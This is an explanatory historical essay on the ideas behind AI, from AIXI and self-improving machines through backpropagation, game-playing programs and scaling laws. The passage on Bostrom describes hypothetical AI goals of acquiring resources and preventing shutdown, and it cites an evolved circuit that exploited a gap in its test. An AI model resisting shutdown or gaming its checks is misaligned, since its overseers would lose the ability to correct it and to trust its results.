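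Hutter acknowledged AIXI's limits. In one of his examples, an agent's first action determines whether it receives reward in every later cycle or in none. The right action differs between two environments, so every agent fails completely in one of them. Hutter did prove the weaker result that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. In 2015 he and Jan Leike showed that this result means very little, because every agent has the same property when the comparison includes all computable environments. They also showed that AIXI can behave badly forever under some choices of the programming language used to measure program length.

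The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, imply that if every possible problem is equally likely, all search methods that never repeat a candidate do equally well on average. For example, if a prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, every order of opening them takes 2.5 tries on average. Newell and Simon had already acknowledged this for solutions scattered at random. The theorems do not apply to AIXI, because Solomonoff's weights give more probability to worlds with short programs. But they do show that "unbiased" is a misleading word for AIXI, since its advantage depends on the world following fairly simple rules.

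Defenders of AIXI usually answer the complaint that it needs too much computation by saying that it defines an ideal and was never a design. Hutter pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has stated exactly what driving well means. He proposed AIXI as an exact statement of the problem of AI. That is a reasonable aim, and a full search of the game tree provides the same kind of statement for chess. Shannon, though, could get from that ideal to a working program by stopping the search early and scoring the positions. AIXI offers much less help with the corresponding step, because a real machine has to choose a representation, whereas AIXI avoids that choice by considering every program. Picturing general intelligence as AIXI with less computing power assumes that practical systems will resemble the ideal.

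### Machines that rewrite themselves

The expectation that an intelligent machine would rapidly improve itself arose separately from the search view. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century (*All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, organism.earth).

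Good expected this machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, learn by reward and punishment, and need teaching much as a child does. His argument applies to any machine that is good enough at design, whether or not it searches. He said little in it about how hard each further improvement would be, but he guessed that if someone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, an ultraintelligent one would probably cost only twice as much.

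*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) turned self-improvement into a search for proofs. A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its goal. It searches for a proof that a change to its code would serve the goal better than continuing to search for other changes. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change. The change can affect any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs. Schmidhuber called every such change globally optimal, because the proof has to show that making the change now is better than waiting for another one.

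Requiring proof makes the design rigorous but nearly unusable. Programmers can seldom prove that a change to a large program will improve it overall, so they make the change and test it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced in 2025, also relies on tests instead of proof. A language model proposes changes to the program's code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks.

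Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made self-rewriting central to his forecasts. He used the term "seed AI" for a program that starts out limited but can understand and improve its own source code. In a 2008 post he used simple equations to explain why such a program might break with past trends. An outside designer of fixed ability might improve a machine by a constant amount m each year, so that its ability rises by mt over t years. If the machine instead improves at a rate proportional to its own ability y, then dy/dt = my, and y grows exponentially. With a starting ability of 1 and m = 0.1, the machine reaches 6 after 50 years in the first case and about 148 in the second.

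Yudkowsky did not think equations this simple could describe a real machine. He knew that feedback can also die out, as it had in Lenat's program Eurisko, which improved some of its own heuristics in the 1980s and then stopped making progress. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall as Eurisko did or to improve very fast, and thought a speed in between unlikely.

### Intelligence measured in bits

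*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed a way to measure what a mind achieves. It divides the number of possible outcomes by the number that the mind would like at least as much as the one it got. The base-2 logarithm of the result is the mind's optimization power in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes are at least that good, so the optimization power is log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. For a one-in-a-million outcome, it is 19.9 bits.

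Ashby had measured selection in a similar way in 1956. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits. A chess program can steer a game into a very small set of winning positions and be useless at everything else.

One commenter objected that the measure doesn't count a solver's attempts. A program that tests a million candidates and a person who thinks of the same answer immediately both score 19.9 bits. That is a serious gap if the aim is to measure efficiency. Because the measure describes only the result, a high score is also no evidence of search, though Yudkowsky's vocabulary of targets, spaces and search can suggest that a powerful mind works by examining options.

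### Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture and content

AIXI's formula fits on one line, which makes it natural to expect that general intelligence has a compact core that someone might find through insight. Yudkowsky believed something similar, though he thought real minds would need more machinery than AIXI. In late 2008 he debated the idea with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

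Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, meaning the way a mind learns and reasons, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. He used "insight" to mean knowledge about a search space that lets a solver skip most of it, as calculus does for many problems in physics. He thought one project might find enough of these insights to build an AI that could find the rest by itself, and that the project could then go from unremarkable to far beyond everyone else within weeks or even hours.

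Yudkowsky drew his main evidence from biology. Human brains are only about three times the size expected for a primate with a body like ours, yet people can do science and chimpanzees cannot. Natural selection produced this difference without insight, and apparently without improvements becoming harder to find. Neurons are less than a millionth as fast as transistors, and human reasoning has obvious faults, so he thought intelligence could go well beyond the human level.

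Hanson answered that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements by large numbers of people. He later compared a mind to New York City, which is enormously valuable because countless details fit together, and which nobody could surpass by discovering a brilliant theory of cities. On his account, people overtook chimpanzees because language let them accumulate each other's discoveries. Obvious faults do not prove that improvement is easy, since a person can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

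Hanson also thought that what a mind knows matters more than its architecture. He pointed out that Lenat had drawn the same lesson from Eurisko, which Yudkowsky admired, and that this had led him to start Cyc. Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless. His test was to replace all the English names in a program with random symbols and see what it could still do. Deep Blue would play as before, but he thought most of Cyc's apparent knowledge would vanish, because it existed only for people who could read the names. Hanson replied that a person whose words were all replaced by random symbols couldn't hold a conversation either.

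They also disagreed about speed. Hanson estimated that an AI that went from insignificance to world domination in a week would have to double its abilities about 60 times, or once every 2.8 hours. No economy had ever grown remotely that fast. Yudkowsky said this was not quite his scenario. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, and thought his argument would still hold even if the takeoff lasted two years.

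Large language models later supported parts of both positions. They receive words as arbitrary numbers, as in Yudkowsky's test, and learn to use them from patterns in enormous amounts of text. Hanson was right that a capable system would need a vast amount of content. But a fairly short training program was enough to absorb that content, and nobody had to enter it statement by statement. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the ability to learn matters more than a store of facts. Neither result shows how fast a system can improve itself once it does AI research.

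### Bostrom's planner

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought many of these ideas to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He pictured a machine that has a goal and a model of how the world responds to its actions, and that searches for the plan that scores best. This picture resembles AIXI, which Bostrom used to illustrate an ideal agent.

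Someone could change the goal of such a machine and leave the rest alone. This makes it easy to see why Bostrom thought that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Many different goals would also share some intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and preventing anyone from switching the machine off.

The picture also implies that the machine's plans could be very strange. People consider few plans, and most of those are variations on what other people do. A planner that compares a huge number of plans picks the one with the highest score and ignores anything the score leaves out. If a delivery robot's score includes only speed, the robot will take a crowded pavement over a safe route to save one minute.

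Bostrom described a real case of a search producing something its designers had not imagined. Researchers used an evolutionary search, which varies designs at random and keeps the best, to find a circuit that produced a regular oscillating signal. One circuit met the test by acting as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The example shows that powerful search can exploit gaps in a test, but this search had no information about what the researchers wanted beyond the test itself. A machine that had learned a great deal about people might propose more familiar plans, though knowing what people want would not by itself make that its goal.

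Bostrom described the rate of improvement as the optimization power that goes into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the effort doubles, progress is twice as fast, but if the difficulty doubles too, the rate stays the same. Hanson and Yudkowsky had in effect disagreed about both quantities. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting decades was less likely than a faster one.

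He did not claim the first such machine would be a version of AIXI, and he also discussed copying human brains into computers and building AI from neural networks. But much of the book's argument about goals and plans is easiest to apply to a machine whose goal, model and search are separate parts, as in Deep Blue. Designers need experiments to find out whether a trained network develops anything like these parts, because they cannot tell from the training program.

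## Learned representations replace hand-written ones, 1986 to 2017

People wrote the representations used by chess programs, DENDRAL and Cyc, and most of the heuristics too. From 1986, neural networks with several trainable layers began to learn representations from examples, and by 2017 they had overtaken hand-written methods at recognising photographs and at playing backgammon, Go and chess. Some of these systems also searched, so they provide evidence about how much search a machine still needs once it has learned its representations.

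### Backpropagation on a network with four weights

Rosenblatt's perceptron could adjust only its last layer of connections. When the output was wrong, nobody had an efficient way to work out which middle units should change. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described an efficient method in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Others had found versions of it earlier, but this paper made it widely known. The method runs the network forwards to get an answer, then works backwards from the error to calculate how each weight affects it.

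An example network has one input, two middle units called A and B, and one output unit. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on its connections and adds the results. It then turns the total, x, into an output y = 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises from 0 to 1 along a smooth S-shaped curve as x increases. The slope of the curve at any point is y(1 − y).

Suppose the input and the right answer are both 1. The weights from the input to A and B are both 0, and the weights from A and B to the output unit are 4 and −4. A and B each have a total of 0, so each outputs 0.5. The output unit's total is 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, so the network's answer is 0.5. The error is half the square of the difference, ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125.

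The backward pass finds how fast the error changes with each quantity, starting at the output:

| Quantity | Calculation | Slope of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The network's answer | 0.5 − 1 | −0.5 |
| The output unit's total | −0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) | −0.125 |
| Each weight into the output unit | −0.125 × 0.5 | −0.0625 |
| A's output | −0.125 × 4 | −0.5 |
| B's output | −0.125 × −4 | +0.5 |
| The weight from the input to A | −0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 | −0.125 |
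| The weight from the input to B | +0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 | +0.125 |

A negative slope means that raising the quantity reduces the error. A and B produced the same output, but A pushes the answer up and B pushes it down, so the method raises one weight and lowers the other. The method is an answer to Minsky's credit-assignment problem for layered networks. The training program then subtracts a fraction of each slope from the corresponding weight. If it subtracts the whole slope, the network's answer rises from 0.50 to 0.58.

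Minsky's black-box method finds the same slopes by trial. Raising the weight into A by 0.01 and running the network again lowers the error by about 0.00125, which also gives a slope of −0.125. But this method needs a separate run for each weight, whereas the backward pass finds all the slopes at once by using each result to calculate the next. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), calculating all the slopes always takes less than six times as long as one run of the network, and typically two to three times as long. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a figure of four to five times. The main drawback of the backward pass is memory use, since the program has to keep the results of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them.

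The saving hardly matters for a network with four weights, but AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, had 60 million. Trial changes would have needed 60 million runs for each step of training. If a forward and backward pass together take about as long as three runs, trial changes would have made training 20 million times slower, and AlexNet would have taken about 300,000 years to train instead of five to six days.

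### Concepts that nobody programmed

Rumelhart and colleagues also showed that the middle units could come to represent useful concepts. They trained a network on facts about an English family and an Italian family, each with 12 people and the same family tree. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to name the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate Colin's nationality or generation.

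After training, one of the six units that encoded people mainly distinguished English from Italian. Another encoded the person's generation, and another the branch of the family. The network was trained on 100 of the 104 facts and got the other four right. Four facts is a very small test, but the network could generalize to them because most of the units ignored nationality, so whatever it learned about an English person also applied to the corresponding Italian.

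McCarthy had pointed out that a prover that can refer only to squares and dominoes cannot express the colour argument for the mutilated checkerboard. Here, gradient descent produced concepts that were missing from the input, although people had chosen the task and the number of units.

### Why the flat landscape was less of a problem

Minsky had expected hill-climbing to fail on hard problems because most small changes would have no effect. Smooth units remove one cause of this. If a unit can only be on or off, a small change in its total input usually doesn't change its output. If its output follows an S-shaped curve instead, every small change alters the output a little, and the error with it.

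But the curve is nearly flat at both ends. At a total of 10, its slope is about 0.00005, so a unit with a total that high hardly learns. AlexNet used units that output 0 for a negative total and the total itself for a positive one, so the slope is 1 for every positive total. In one test, a network of these units reached a given accuracy six times faster than one with units that used the S-shaped curve.

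Even smooth units need a task that gives some credit for partial success, which Simon's safe without the clicks does not.

Larger networks are also less likely to get stuck at a poor local minimum, a point where every small change makes the error worse although a much better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this happened very rarely, and only when a network had just enough connections for its task. Adding a few more connections created paths around the barriers that had trapped it.

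A rough calculation shows why this might be so. At a local minimum, the error must rise in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to lead up or down, independently of the others, a level point in a network with ten weights would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a minimum. With 1,000 weights, the chance would be about 1 in 10^301. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review more careful arguments of this kind, which theorists borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, and note that nobody has verified the assumptions for networks used in practice.

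Huang and Deng also describe measurements showing that the error around trained networks curves strongly in a few directions and is nearly flat in most others. So Minsky was partly right, since most small changes make little difference. But the gradient points along the few directions that matter, and much of the flatness is harmless because the error there is already low. Researchers who trained the same kind of network twice, from different starting points, have found paths between the two solutions along which the error stays low.

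This does not fully explain why training works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that there is no general reason why a method that only moves downhill should find the best solution to an arbitrary problem of this type. Fitting the training examples also doesn't guarantee good results on new ones. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues are optimistic about finding a theory, but say that no unified framework yet explains why or how networks learn so well, and that people discovered most training methods by trial and error.

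### TD-Gammon's self-taught judgement

Backgammon was a good test of learning because its dice make deep search impractical. Each turn, a player rolls two dice, which can fall in 21 combinations, and each combination allows about 20 legal moves on average. That gives a branching factor of about 400, compared with 30 to 40 for chess. A program therefore has to judge positions well without looking far ahead.

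*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a neural network that learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself. For every legal move, the network estimated the chances of winning from the resulting position, and the program played the move with the best estimate. After each turn, training adjusted the network's weights to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one. If the network gave White a 60% chance of winning and then 70% one move later, the first estimate had probably been too low. At the end of the game, training brought the final estimate closer to the actual result.

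In symbols, with Yₜ for the estimate at turn t, the change in the weights is

α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ

where the sum runs over all turns k up to the present one. The gradient ∇Yₖ, which comes from backpropagation, shows how each weight affected the estimate at turn k. The step size is α, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the correction goes to earlier estimates. Samuel's checkers program had used the same idea in the 1950s, but it compared each score with the result of a search. Tesauro's program needed only the next position.

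The network started with random weights and played so badly that games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Yet a network with 40 hidden units, given only the positions of the pieces, learned to play at a strong intermediate level within 200,000 games. It matched Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from experts' games using hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade. When Tesauro gave the self-taught network those features too, it became far stronger than any previous program.

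TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points in 51 games against three of the world's best players. Version 2.0, which had trained for much longer and searched two plies, lost 7 points in 38 games against top players. Version 2.1 lost to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. Tesauro increased training and search depth together, so these results do not show how much the second ply contributed.

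TD-Gammon changed how experts played. For about 30 years they had played certain opening rolls by moving a single piece to an exposed point. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two rearmost pieces more highly, and within a few years the old move had almost disappeared from tournaments. Kit Woolsey, a leading analyst, thought the program judged vague positions far better than he did. He could still beat it in positions that a player can calculate exactly, and Tesauro expected a third ply of search to correct many of its mistakes there.

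TD-Gammon's skill came mostly from learning, though some hand-written knowledge remained. Tesauro thought backgammon was unusually well suited to learning because the dice forced the program to try varied positions and made the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. He expected Go and chess to be harder, because the value of a piece in those games depends more on the pieces around it.

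### Why vision resisted hand-written rules

Unlike a chess program, which starts with a list of pieces and squares, an image-recognition program starts with a grid of brightness values, about 150,000 of them for each image AlexNet used. Moving a cat slightly to the left or turning on a lamp changes nearly all of these values. Each value alone is only weak evidence of whether the image contains a cat, so the program has to combine many of them. People recognize a cat immediately but can't explain how, so programmers had even less knowledge to turn into rules than DENDRAL's programmers had got from chemists.

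Vision researchers responded by designing features by hand, such as summaries of the edges in each small patch of an image, and training a fairly simple classifier on them. In a later preface to the AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

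The ImageNet contest compared the two approaches on 1,000 kinds of object. Each entry could make five guesses per photograph and made an error if none was correct. In 2012 AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had 26.2%. Both entries averaged the predictions of several models. AlexNet's entry used seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger collection of images. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error rate of 18.2%, which is a better measure of what learned features contributed.

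AlexNet's first layer learned to detect features much like those a human designer might have chosen, such as edges at various angles and patches of colour. Later layers combined these into more complex features. The network's designers still built in some knowledge of images by making it apply the same detectors all over the picture, because an edge looks the same wherever it is. They also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, because otherwise it would have memorised too many of the originals.

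AlexNet classified a photograph by processing ten overlapping views of it and averaging the results, with no search at run time. This is strong evidence that recognition doesn't require exploring alternatives, but it is little evidence about problems that take many steps to solve. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton gave much of the credit to the researchers who had spent years developing this type of network. They called the labelled photographs, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had assembled, the essential missing ingredient. By 2015 better networks had cut the error to a third of AlexNet's, nearly human level.

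### Go and Monte Carlo tree search

Go requires both judgement and looking ahead, so it was the best test of how the two combine. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture groups that they enclose completely. A typical position has about 250 legal moves. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions per second, a 12-ply search with perfect alpha-beta pruning would take about 18 seconds in chess and four weeks in Go.

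Even then, the machine would have to score the positions it reached. Counting pieces gives a rough score in chess, but all stones in Go are the same, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody could find successful heuristics for Go.

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, the *New York Times* quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go player, as saying that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. If progress had depended only on faster hardware, he might have been right. Each extra ply makes a full search 250 times as long, so searching one ply deeper in the same time takes eight doublings of computer speed.

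In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no evaluation function. The program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves that have done best so far, with some preference for those it has tried less often.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Play the game to the end from there with random or nearly random moves.
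4. Record the result for every move on the path.

If White wins 62 of 100 random games from a position, the position scores 0.62 for White. Random players are terrible at Go, but the side with the better position still tends to win more of these games. The program also spends most of its time on promising moves, so it searches them more deeply than the rest. By 2013 programs of this kind could beat a professional who gave them a four-stone head start, but not on equal terms.

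DeepMind, a company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, which added neural networks to this search. One network suggested moves, and another estimated who would win. AlphaGo first learned from human experts' games and then improved by playing against itself. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui. In March 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

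### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then built AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without any human games, and described it in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its single network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the winner. When the search reaches a new position, the program uses this estimate instead of random playouts.

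At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average estimate over the earlier visits to that move, and U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits. Suppose the constant of proportionality is 5 at some point in the search:

| Move | P | Visits | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
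| A | 0.50 | 9 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The search visits B next because it has already visited A more often. It visits C only if the alternatives turn out badly. This replaces the filter in Shannon's type B programs with one the program learned from experience. It is also safer than Bernstein's seven-move rule because it gives an unlikely move a low priority instead of discarding it.

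During training the program played itself, with 1,600 of these simulations for every move. The search usually found better moves than the network had suggested. If the network gave a move a 10% chance but the move received half of the visits, training raised the network's probability towards 50%. It also moved the network's estimate v towards the actual result of the game, z. For each position, gradient descent reduced

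(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where π is each move's share of the visits, and the last term discourages large weights. The improved network then guided the next round of searches. With better suggestions, the same 1,600 simulations could look further ahead, which produced better moves to learn from.

After 36 hours of training, the first version of AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days it beat that program by 100 games to none, running on one machine with four of Google's AI chips while the older program used 48. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human experts' games. That network predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught one but played worse. The self-taught program found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and some they had never played. It was surprisingly slow to learn about ladders, which are long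 forced captures that human beginners learn early to read out move by move.

A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185. Its network alone, playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability without looking ahead, reached 3,055. That was only 89 points below the AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which relied on extensive search. But it was still far below the full program, which used search to reach a rating 2,130 points higher.

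Better networks also made the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues trained several networks on the same games and combined each with the same search. A more modern network design added over 600 Elo points, and using a single network to propose moves and predict the winner added about 600 more.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Later in 2017, DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, in a program called AlphaZero. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, according to the blog post *truth from zero* (2017). DeepMind's paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

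AlphaZero examined about one position for every 875 that Stockfish did. But each pass through its network took far more arithmetic than Stockfish's evaluation function, and it ran on specialized chips, so it did not necessarily do less calculation. Chess programmers also complained that Stockfish had played with a fixed time per move and without its library of openings. In a later match under fairer conditions, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost 6.

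McCarthy had wanted chess programs to consider only promising moves, as people do. AlphaZero came much closer to this, though it still examined millions of positions a minute. Following AlphaZero's example, Stockfish's programmers replaced the program's hand-written evaluation function with a small neural network but kept its fast alpha-beta search.

### Chess without explicit search

If a network can learn what a search would find, it may not need to search when it plays. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They took 10 million chess games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 0.05 seconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor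 about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates.

To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction. It never evaluates the opponent's replies. This still counts as a tiny, one-ply search under the stricter definition.

The program reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is in the grandmaster range there, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. When the program rated its best five moves as all almost certain to win, its estimates did not show which would finish the game, so Stockfish chose among them.

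The model solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.3% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers. AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%.

One objection is that the network learned from a search engine. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, who develop a rival program, describe the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. Ruoss and colleagues also call it distillation. In effect, they did the searching in advance, and the network learned to generalise from the results. It was also weaker than the search engine, which rated about 2,700 against the same kind of opponents.

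Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, has networks that play at least as well without search. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that they also learn from search, because they are trained to match their move probabilities to how often the search visited each move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of these networks won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) consider "grandmaster" too strong a label on such evidence, because nobody has tested these networks in games with long time limits.

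Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a Leela network by having it play itself without search. Its score on a set of puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. The network mostly learned to pick winning moves that it had already ranked second or third, and did not learn to pick any that it had given a very low probability. So self-play refined what the network had learned from search but added little that was new. When they trained it on puzzles alone, it got better at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points, which suggests that puzzle scores are a poor measure of how well a network plays.

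These networks may also do something like search internally. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that a Leela network computes good future moves within a single pass. "Without explicit search" therefore means only that the program has no separate procedure for exploring moves.

### How much the trained networks gained from search

For three self-taught programs, researchers have measured the same network with and without tree search:

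| Program | Most probable move | Best-scoring legal move | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The Go ratings come from Silver and colleagues and the chess ratings from Ruoss and colleagues, so ratings can be compared only within a row. The Go program had five seconds per move, while the chess programs ran just 400 simulations. Even so, search made every program much stronger, adding at least 440 points to its rating.

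These differences do not measure search's share of the program's ability, because the search would have had almost nothing to guide it without a trained network, and the network had learned mostly from earlier searches. Leela's network without search is nearly as strong as AlphaZero with search, so better learning can replace a moderate amount of search at run time.

It is less clear whether learning can replace search in training. TD-Gammon's first version came close to the best players with no tree search at any stage, but backgammon depends more on judgement than on calculation. In chess, the closest example in Ruoss and colleagues' tests is GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model trained on text rather than a chess engine's estimates. It was rated 1,755 against other programs, about the rating of a decent club player. Every chess network that plays at master level without search has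 learned from a stronger program that uses it.

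## How learned models changed the expected path to general intelligence, 1988 to 2026

AlexNet could only label photographs and AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so in 2017 it was still reasonable to expect general intelligence to come from a large collection of separate programs. Within a few years, researchers were training a single model on enormous amounts of text and adapting it to many tasks. That changed what they thought they lacked, which abilities they expected machines to gain first, and how they predicted when general intelligence would arrive.

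### Moravec's forecasts from computer speed

The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s depended on how quickly people would find good heuristics, a rate nobody could measure. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on computer speed instead. He estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain, and then when people could afford one.

Hans Moravec based his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain on the retina, because programmers had already written code that did a similar job. In 1998 he estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching all of it would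 take about 10^14 instructions per second. In 1988 he had put the figure at about 10^13, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

The hardware arrived sooner than Moravec had predicted. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could perform more than 10^13 operations per second, but nobody had a program that would make it as intelligent as a person. Moravec had expected software to keep up because AI programs had tended to improve whenever researchers got faster machines. He was partly right, since AlexNet also depended on graphics cards. But he calculated only the computing power needed to run a mind, and a learned model also needs computing power for training.

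### One model for many tasks

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky described intelligence as the work of many small agents, each doing something simple. Expert systems and game programs fit this view, and anyone who held it could expect broad ability to come last, once there were enough specialized programs to combine.

Language models reversed the order. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This one task draws on many subjects, because a model needs some geography to predict the end of a sentence about Peru's capital and some mathematics to predict the next line of a proof. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and Google showed that a network trained first on plain text, and then briefly on a particular task, often beat networks designed for that task.

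OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, often did not need the second stage. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues showed that if a user typed a few examples of a task, the model could usually continue the pattern. Ernst and Newell had to write out the states, operators and differences for each of the General Problem Solver's eleven tasks, but a GPT-3 user could describe a new task in a few lines of English.

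GPT-3 could attempt many kinds of tasks but was unreliable, even at arithmetic that any computer of the 1950s could have done. When given examples to follow in OpenAI's tests, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time, but it got only about 80% of three-digit sums and a quarter of four-digit sums right.

Further training made such models more useful at modest cost. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on answers that people had written or ranked. Testers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. A large network may still contain something like Minsky's specialists, but nobody had to design them or work out how to connect them.

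### Scaling laws

Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one, so a lower average is better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text or the computation used in training. If the model and the amount of text grew in the right proportions, the loss L depended on the computation C roughly as

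L ∝ C^−0.05

Ten times the computation therefore reduces the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the computation.

Those returns were poor, much like the returns on faster computers in chess, but they were predictable, and companies could spread the cost of training over everyone who used the model. A theorem-proving researcher in 1970 couldn't have told a sponsor what a computer ten times as fast would achieve. From 2020, a laboratory could train several small models and extrapolate from their losses to estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

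Kaplan's group recommended spending most of any extra computation on larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that this left the models short of text. They fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constant is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a laboratory with a fixed budget has to trade one off against the other. DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher, and Hoffmann's group used a similar amount of computation to train a smaller one, Chinchilla, on more text:

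| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

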